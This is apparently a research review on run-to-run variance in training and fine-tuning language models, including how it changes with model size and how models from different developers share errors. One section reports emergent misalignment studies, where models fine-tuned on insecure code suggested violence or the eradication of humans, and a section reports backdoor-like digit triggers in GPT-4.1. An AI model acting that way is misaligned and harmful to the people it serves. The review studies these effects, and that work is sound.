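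Fine-tuning still involves some randomness. As with the 100 BERT models, the seed sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of a classifier's new output layer. Training also often uses dropout, which switches off random units. Developers often fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and uses W + BA in its place, where A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and BA has rank 32, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The seed sets the starting values of A.

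A larger pretrained model might make repeated fine-tuning runs even more alike, because it often needs a smaller change to learn a new task. But it also has more layers for the training signal to pass through and more ways to fit the same examples, and both could make the runs differ more.

### BERT-base and BERT-large

In the most thorough comparison of two sizes, Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base (12 layers, about 110 million parameters) and BERT-large (24 layers, about 340 million) 1,000 times each on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the two sentences in a pair mean the same thing. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

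| Standard deviation across 1,000 runs (points) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test accuracy | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated underlying accuracy | 0.21 | 2.08 |
| Noise from the limited number of test pairs | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The last row follows from the other two, because the variance in measured accuracy is roughly the sum of the underlying variance and the noise. The noise is almost the same for both models, so nearly all of the difference in their measured variance comes from how much quality differs between runs. The larger model's underlying accuracy had about 100 times the variance of the smaller one's.

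How much runs differ affects whether it is worth training several times and keeping the best one. For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, a good validation score predicted a good test score, so choosing among seeds would find a better model.

The gap between the most and least accurate BERT-large runs was more than 15 points, which suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. If 98% of runs had identical accuracy and the other 2% scored 15 points lower, the standard deviation would still be 15 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 2.1 points. The larger model could therefore have been just as repeatable as the smaller one in 98 runs out of 100.

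### Why fine-tuning runs fail

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, investigated runs that ended no better than always giving the most common answer. They studied three large models: BERT-large, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They did not show results for BERT-base because they confirmed earlier reports that it was stable.

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small training sets cause the variation between runs, as researchers had thought. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed when they kept the usual three passes through the data, which meant far fewer training steps. When they trained for as many steps as on the full set, the spread between runs was almost as small as before the cut, and only one run failed across the three tasks.

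Another explanation for the failed runs was that fine-tuning made the models forget what they had learned in pretraining, but Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the forgetting was a result of the failure, not its cause. The failed runs had not learned the new task either. On one two-answer task, their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss a model gets by giving each answer a probability of 50%.

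They traced the failures to vanishing gradients. The gradient determines how training changes each weight, and it passes from the output down through the layers. In a failed run they examined, it was large enough only in the top layers, so the lower layers hardly changed. In a successful run, it started small but grew, and by the end it was nearly 100 times larger.

One cause was a detail of Adam, the method that BERT's developers used to adjust the weights. Adam normally multiplies the learning rate at step t by a correction,

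√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ),

which is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. It therefore keeps the early steps small. The standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT left the correction out. Mosbach and colleagues restored it alongside the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, and results across 25 seeds became much more consistent. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also worked.

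Jordan's comparison may therefore reflect the recipe more than the model's size. The deeper model may have been easier to destabilize, and a recipe that suits a 12-layer network may not suit one with 24 layers. Mosbach and colleagues did not compare the two sizes under the improved recipe, so their results don't show which would vary more once the failures were eliminated.

Even when training succeeded, runs with almost the same training loss late in training still differed noticeably in accuracy on held-out examples. This part of the variance is closer to underdetermination, because the training loss did not separate the better runs from the worse ones.

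### Individual answers, and a larger model

Failures like these may also explain much of the spread in a more recent study. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. They measured the spread in average scores (the "macro" effect) and how often pairs of runs gave the same answer (the "micro" effect). The table shows six of the tasks, with agreement converted into churn. The ceiling on churn is twice the average error rate, as before.

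| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Churn | Ceiling on churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% | 29.9% |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% | 63.2% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% | 42.0% |
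| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% | 53.6% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% | 60.8% |

A standard deviation of 18 points on a two-answer task is hard to produce without failed runs. For example, three runs at 84% and two at 48% would average 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Such failures aren't inevitable on RTE, because Zhou and colleagues also ran it as part of another collection of tasks, where the five runs averaged 84.0%.

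With larger training sets, the spread in accuracy tended to be only slightly smaller (a correlation of −0.25), and runs tended to agree somewhat more (0.41). This is consistent with Mosbach and colleagues' finding that the number of training steps matters more than the number of examples.

One of the examples of hidden disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' study is unreliable. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% on MRPC, but also that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of questions. Two models with 90.3% accuracy must both be right on at least 80.6%, so at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else. The study also covers only one size of model, so it shows that fine-tuned runs can disagree but not whether a larger model would make them more alike.

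Fine-tuning can still be unstable at a much larger scale. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 4 billion of those parameters for each token. Three runs with different seeds, which changed only LoRA's starting values and the order of the data, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek questions.

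In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the instructions asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its logic score was 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0. The researchers found that changing the seed could make a model more likely to answer "unknown" instead of "true", which lowers the score without necessarily reducing the model's ability to reason.

Other behavior varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. This company preprint covers three runs of one setup, and its estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. It can't show whether a smaller model would vary more or less, but it does show that 36 billion parameters and a shared starting point don't guarantee similar runs.

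### When only the order of the data differs

All the tests above used inputs close to the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned image models on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The models had to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. The objects came from four sets: random squiggles, handwritten characters, colored shapes with textures, and photographs of real things. The researchers trained each model on one set and tested it on all four.

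Some of the networks were pretrained with CLIP, which trains an image network to match pictures with their captions. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned each of these networks with five seeds, and they report that the only randomness in fine-tuning was how the examples were grouped into batches.

The best network overall was a transformer fine-tuned on squiggles. Four of its five runs answered almost perfectly on the three unfamiliar sets, while one did much worse on all three. A ResNet fine-tuned on handwritten characters split similarly, with three runs scoring above 80% and two doing much worse. These differences were hard to see in ordinary test scores, where the typical run scored 99.6% on squiggles and 97.4% on characters.

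The order of the examples therefore appears to decide whether a run starting from the same pretrained weights learns a general notion of sameness or something narrower that works on the training objects. The transformer has 86 million parameters and the ResNet 23 million, but they also differ in design and in the objects they trained on. One transformer run in five failed, compared with two ResNet runs in five, and these counts are far too small to show an effect of size.

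Other training data made the runs fail alike. When Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on photographs and tested it on squiggles, the median score was 50.0%, the same as guessing, so at least three of the five runs had learned nothing that carried over. Photographs differ in color and texture as well as shape, so a network can solve the training task without comparing shapes.

### A larger average effect is not a smaller spread

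The most worrying fine-tuning results concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. The model sometimes suggested violence or called for the eradication of humans in response to questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning data fit at least two ways of behaving, writing bad code but otherwise behaving normally or being harmful in general, and do not show which is right.

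*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behavior on prompts outside the training topic, the content of that behavior must also fall outside the topic, and the change must not come merely from a loss of ability. A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not meet the definition.

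Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code changes with model size, using GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To avoid being shut down, I'm willing to", three times each. Another language model scored each completion from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means that insecure code made the model less aligned.

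The average effect rose with model size (correlation 0.67, p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein also report separate results for two seeds, which give a rough idea of the spread between runs. The table lists the 11 models with results for both seeds. "Clear" means that the insecure copy was worse by more than sampling error would easily explain (p < 0.05).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Gap between seeds | Seeds with a clear effect |
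|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1.36 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |
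| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0 |

The gap between seeds does not shrink as models grow. It averages 0.83 for the three models above 200 billion parameters and 0.46 for the five models with 30 billion or fewer, and one of the two largest models has the widest gap. But the gap between two values is a crude estimate of spread, and some of it comes from scoring a limited number of completions. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, an effect of 1.34 with p = 0.205 implies a sampling error of about 1.06 points, so the difference of 0.95 between its seeds could easily be noise. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same calculation gives sampling errors of about 0.18, so its gap of 0.70 is harder to attribute to noise.

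If the question is only whether a model becomes misaligned, the results of the two seeds differ mostly in the middle of the size range. With both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes misaligned and the smallest models don't. A larger average effect can produce this pattern even if the spread between runs stays the same. Suppose a run counts as misaligned if its effect exceeds 1, and effects vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 at every size.

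| Average effect | Runs that count as misaligned | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.1% |

Large models that all become misaligned after the same fine-tuning would have little run-to-run variance and a strong shared bias.

The relation with size is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be responsible for the correlation, or that it could reflect differences between model families. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the figure is an outside estimate. An earlier study they cite, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found that larger models were less misaligned, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.07). When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, the correlation rose to 0.90. But that advice is closely related to the test questions about harm,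 and all 12 models became misaligned on those questions.

Seeds also affected how early the effect appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during 40 training steps and looked for the last copy that was not yet clearly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, while for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8 with both. A developer who stopped both Qwen runs at step 20 might therefore find that only one looked safe, even though both would show nearly the same effect with further training.

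Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. But each combination was trained with only one seed, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Other studies report only an average over several training runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, generally reports the mean of three runs.

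### Searching for a better-aligned solution

If the fine-tuning data permit both narrow and broad misbehavior, some runs might fit the data equally well and still behave well elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly, which might push the model out of one solution and into another.

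The researchers then compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions. A large gap in score would reveal a solution that fits the data better and misbehaves less. The gaps were small and shrank as they used more test questions, which suggests that much of what remained was measurement noise. In general, runs with lower training loss behaved worse.

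Zhang and colleagues suggest that the schedules may all have led to the same solution, or to different solutions that all cause broad misalignment. Either would make the outcome look more like a shared bias than an accident of training. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and it varied the learning rate, not the seed, so it can't rule out a rare well-behaved run of the kind that appears once in 50 seeds. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training topic, which would be an inductive bias toward general misalignment.

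The pretrained model also helps determine which questions bring out bad behavior. Zhang and colleagues used the internal activations that each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well behaved the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Different fine-tuning datasets did not give nearly the same score on every question, so the pretrained model does not determine everything.

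*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Runs that use the same dataset with different seeds could therefore agree closely because they all picked up the same accidental feature, and that agreement could disappear if researchers reworded the examples.

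## Can runs of the same size split into success and failure?

On some tasks, runs of the same model size either learn a skill almost completely or barely learn it, with few in between. The share of runs that succeed usually rises with size. Variance between runs is therefore small when nearly all of them fail, largest when about half succeed, and small again when nearly all succeed. This means that making a model larger can increase the variance before reducing it. The best evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks with many seeds per size. The evidence for large language models is much weaker.

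### Longer sums than in training

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models with different seeds at each size. One series varied the width of the networks by using six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads each. An attention head picks out which earlier tokens matter for the current one. The other series varied depth, using 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each.

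At the smallest sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. With two heads in the first series, or three layers in the second, the runs abruptly split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. Above that size, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did those runs' average accuracy. The most common score instead jumped from low to high at a larger size.

This could explain emergence, the sudden appearance of a skill at a certain model size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so a plot of their scores can jump when one model happens to fall in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a jump or a steady climb from the same experiment by choosing which seeds to plot.

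Sceptics of emergence argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time would get a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 99% of the time would do so 67% of the time. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst digit in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and found that the runs still formed two groups.

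The chance of success does not always rise with size. In a second task, models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and were then tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. As four-layer models got wider, the share of successful runs fell over part of the range before rising, although the successful runs themselves kept improving. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the training lengths, but all of them failed at 60 regardless of width, so their runs agreed with one another.

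Width and depth may also have different effects. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the same work, reported that depth changed the chance of success while width improved the successful runs. In the 2026 version's addition results, increasing either one raises the chance of success and improves the successful runs.

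### Why variance can rise before it falls

Score each run 1 if it learns the skill and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of learning it. The average score is p. A successful run lies 1 − p above the average and a failed run lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If each run succeeds with probability p, the variance in success across runs is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p = 0.5. The chance that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is twice the variance, 2p(1 − p).

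Model size could affect p if, for example, a skill requires one particular attention pattern. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning such a pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn the right one. If each head has a 10% chance and one success is enough, a network with H heads learns the skill with probability p = 1 − 0.9^H.

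| Heads | Runs that learn the skill | Variance, p(1 − p) | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.090 | 18% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.154 | 31% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.226 | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.245 | 49% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.151 | 30% |
| 32 | 97% | 0.033 | 7% |

Comparing 2 heads with 8 would suggest that larger models vary more, comparing 8 with 32 that they vary less, and comparing 2 with 16 that size makes almost no difference. These numbers are only illustrative, since Baherwani and colleagues found that real skills depend on several heads learning complementary patterns.

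For test scores, the gap between the groups matters too. If successful runs average s and failed runs average f, the split adds p(1 − p)(s − f)² to the variance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten training runs of an agent in which about 60% of the runs scored near 0.80 and 40% near 0.09. By this formula, the split alone gives a standard deviation of 0.35, and no run scored near the average of 0.52. With only ten runs, a test for two separate groups gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

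A split is easy to miss with only a few seeds. If 80% of runs succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome 52% of the time. Even if 50% succeed, all three will match 25% of the time. Most of the comparisons across sizes in the previous sections used two to five seeds.

### Scores on MMLU

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report using 80 seeds for each mixture, although an appendix mentions only 20 for some results.

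When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The larger model's runs also split, but at smaller shares of MMLU questions, and at 10% they all scored around 25% or higher.

The split at 10% is unlikely to be an accident, because it also appeared in the loss, where a test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). But it says little about separate pretraining runs of large models, for several reasons:

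- All the runs of a given size started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the replaced layers.
- Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model did not answer in the required format. The split mostly separates runs that learned the format from runs that did not, and says less about knowledge.
- The larger model made five passes through the data and the smaller one two, so size was not the only difference.
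- Two sizes can't show how the probability of success changes between them.

The ten 7-billion-parameter models described earlier also had trouble with the letter format, but their scores did not visibly split into groups.

The results show that size and data can partly substitute for each other. A mixture on which some of the smaller model's runs succeed and others fail may be easy for the larger model. With fewer MMLU questions, the smaller model would presumably fail in every run while the larger model's runs split, and variance would appear to rise with size.

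### How the data choose between two rules

A run that can't add long numbers is simply wrong, but in other experiments runs split between two coherent rules, as the BERT models did on HANS. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Given the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," a model that follows the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that follows the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

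Every training question fitted both rules, and every run answered new questions of the same kind perfectly. The out-of-distribution test used only statements on which the rules differ, so a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

A second task, in which the models copied statements, decided between the rules. Some statements were center-embedded, with a clause such as "who doesn't sing" between the subject and its verb. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait."

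| Statements to copy | Behavior on questions where the rules differ |
|---|---|
| None, or only right-branching | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Runs reliably followed the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% center-embedded | Runs that settled were split between the two rules |
| Only center-embedded | Runs strongly favored the hierarchical rule |

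The copied statements never showed how to form a question, but they still influenced how models did it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what copying requires. In right-branching sentences, a model can predict a verb from the noun just before it, but in center-embedded sentences it has to keep track of which subject goes with which verb. A model that has learned this structure for copying tends to use it for questions too.

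Runs with stable behavior nearly always ended at 0% or 100% accuracy on unfamiliar questions. In other runs, this accuracy swung up and down during training while accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect, so the measured result partly depended on when training stopped.

The results also depended on how many distinct sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than 5, models memorized them and applied the hierarchical rule only to similar sentences. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds. With at least 50, runs reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. More varied data therefore increased the variance between seeds before reducing it, as increasing model size can.

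Zhao and colleagues compared model sizes on the same task, with 80 seeds per size and 90% center-embedded statements. The three-layer models formed a single group scoring around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The researchers suggest that the smaller models could not fully learn either rule.

Pairwise disagreement might have fallen instead. If two small models each answered a random 70% of questions correctly, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of questions. If 90% of the larger models followed the hierarchical rule and the rest the linear one, a random pair would disagree on every question 18% of the time and on none otherwise, for an average disagreement of 18%. The published scores don't show whether the small models made the same mistakes, so the actual disagreement is unknown.

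Another experiment found that larger models could follow more than one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so checking the nesting and comparing the numbers gave the same answers. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and those trained with a penalty on large weights all compared the numbers. Models with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings. Two-layer models favored nesting more than three-layer models did, so adding depth did not push runs steadily toward one rule.

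These networks are tiny, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once. The three studies of rules and length also share several authors.

### Old skills and new ones

A separate group, Baherwani and colleagues, looked for the same pattern in the ten PolyPythias runs of each size. They gave each model a string followed by all but the last token of the same string, and checked whether it predicted the missing token. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

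The skill appeared abruptly in each run, at the same time as the attention patterns it needs. To test whether the patterns were the cause, the researchers copied them from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the one just before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the obstacle seems to have been learning which tokens to attend to.

At around 124 million parameters, most runs still could not do a harder task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A researcher testing models of roughly this size would find hardly any variance between runs on repeated strings, but could find a good deal on the harder task once some runs began to learn it.

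Even the easier skill may be less consistent across runs than it looks. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Each result also rests on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tested 410-million-parameter models on several copying prompts, their table of runs that solved every prompt listed only seven of the ten.

Averages over many skills hide such splits. Suppose a test covers 1,000 independent skills, and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one. Two runs would differ on about half of the skills, but the standard deviation of their average scores would be only 1.6 points. This helps explain how next-token predictions can converge with size while runs still differ on particular abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' language models, the ordinary training loss formed one smooth group across 80 seeds, while the loss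 on MMLU formed several.

Two results from much larger models fit this account, though neither tests it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three seeds for each setting. Across seeds, the share of hard programming problems solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion. Models of both sizes could already write code before this training, so it improved an existing skill.

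The other result concerns a skill that the model had to infer. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, on strings of digits that each contained a US president's number. A string containing 16, for example, signaled the model to behave like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. With some random seeds, the model went from chance to perfect accuracy on presidents left out of the fine-tuning data, and with others it failed. The training loss showed no corresponding jump in the successful runs.

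## Do larger models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers, and more accurate models share them more often. Studies of this overlap include models with tens of billions of parameters, whereas most comparisons between seeds stop at 1 billion. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap is surprising, because some questions are hard for every model and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Most of the tests use exam questions, which training data cover fairly well, so the results are weak evidence about behavior that the data don't determine.

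### What a comparison across developers can show

A seed test changes only the random seed. Two models from different developers also differ in data, architecture, size and training procedure, any of which could explain a disagreement between them. If they agree, the cause must be something they share despite these differences, such as text from the public web or the test questions.

At sizes where nobody has repeated training often enough to compare runs, agreement between different developers' models is indirect evidence that runs of one recipe with different seeds would also agree. Two such runs share nearly everything that two developers' models share, and much more, so they should usually agree at least as closely. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, for example, separate runs agreed slightly more if they shared pretraining data. But runs of one recipe could agree closely even if different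 developers' models did not.

### Identical wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. It compares pairs of models using answers from two public leaderboards. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other is Stanford's HELM, which includes commercial models and uses the four-option questions of MMLU.

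| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement on errors | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of such questions, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement this close suggests a hidden connection, so the number of developers may overstate the number of independently trained models.

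The researchers then used regression to estimate how each property of a pair affects its agreement on errors, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Property of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not included |
| Both models 1 SD more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
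| Both models 1 SD larger than average | +0.3 | Not included |
| Gap in size 1 SD wider than average | −2.2 | Not included |

More accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies. Among models on Hugging Face, this holds even when their architectures also differ. Larger models are usually more accurate, so they tend to agree more too, but size has almost no additional effect in a regression that controls for accuracy.

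The effect of accuracy is smaller when agreement is measured as how often two models' answers match on questions that at least one of them gets wrong. By this measure, two models that are both 1 SD more accurate than average agree 2.2 points more on Hugging Face and 8.0 points more on HELM. The regression overstates the precision of the estimates. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects many data points.

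Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Some are nearly right, and more accurate models may prefer those. Errors in the official answers could also make accurate models' wrong answers match more often. Suppose 5% of a test's official answers are wrong and two models both give the true answer on those questions. If both models also miss another 20% of the questions and choose randomly among three wrong options there, their answers match on (5 + 20/3)/25, or 47%, of the questions they are marked wrong on. If they both miss only another 3%, the figure is (5 + 1)/8, or 75%. The more accurate pair has the higher figure even though both pairs match on only a third of their real mistakes.

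### Similarity after adjusting for accuracy

Goel and colleagues call their replacement for error consistency Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the same form:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same average probabilities on the correct option would reach. If those averages are p and q, and each question has n options, it equals

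pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1).

Their worked example has two questions with two options each.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (A is correct) | A 90%, B 10% | A 70%, B 30% | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 (B is correct) | A 80%, B 20% | A 60%, B 40% | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is the average, 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105/0.495, or about 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models prefer A each time and so get the same questions right.

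Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, ranging from at most a few hundred million parameters to over 100 billion. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects.

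But CAPA depends on how confident models are. Suppose two identical models give the correct answer 60% and the wrong one 40% on every two-option question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so their CAPA is 0. If they instead put 100% on one option for each question and were right on 60% of the questions, their CAPA would be 1. Rising confidence could therefore look like rising similarity. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each model's preferred answer, and similarity still rose with accuracy, so confidence doesn't fully explain the trend. Another measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend.

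They also checked whether hard questions caused the trend. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly, and average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. But this check averages over models of all accuracies, so it does not show whether similarity would still rise with accuracy if the baseline accounted for difficulty.

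### What counts as independent?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) define monoculture as models agreeing more than they would if they were independent, and argue that measuring this excess makes sense only after the researcher has chosen a baseline. Both studies above use baselines that treat all questions as equally hard.

For example, suppose two models are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. Each is 50% accurate overall, so error consistency is calculated as if independent models would be both right or both wrong half the time. But if the models are independent on each question, they will be both right or both wrong 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. Their error consistency is then (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.64, despite their independence on each question.

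Jo and colleagues include difficulty by using item response theory, a method that psychologists use to design exams. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each item i a difficulty dᵢ and a sensitivity to ability aᵢ, and assumes that

probability that model j is correct on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An item here is one answer option, not one question, so a model is correct on it if it chooses a right option or passes over a wrong one. The method can therefore learn that a particular wrong option tempts many models. Whatever correlation remains after fitting these quantities is the excess.

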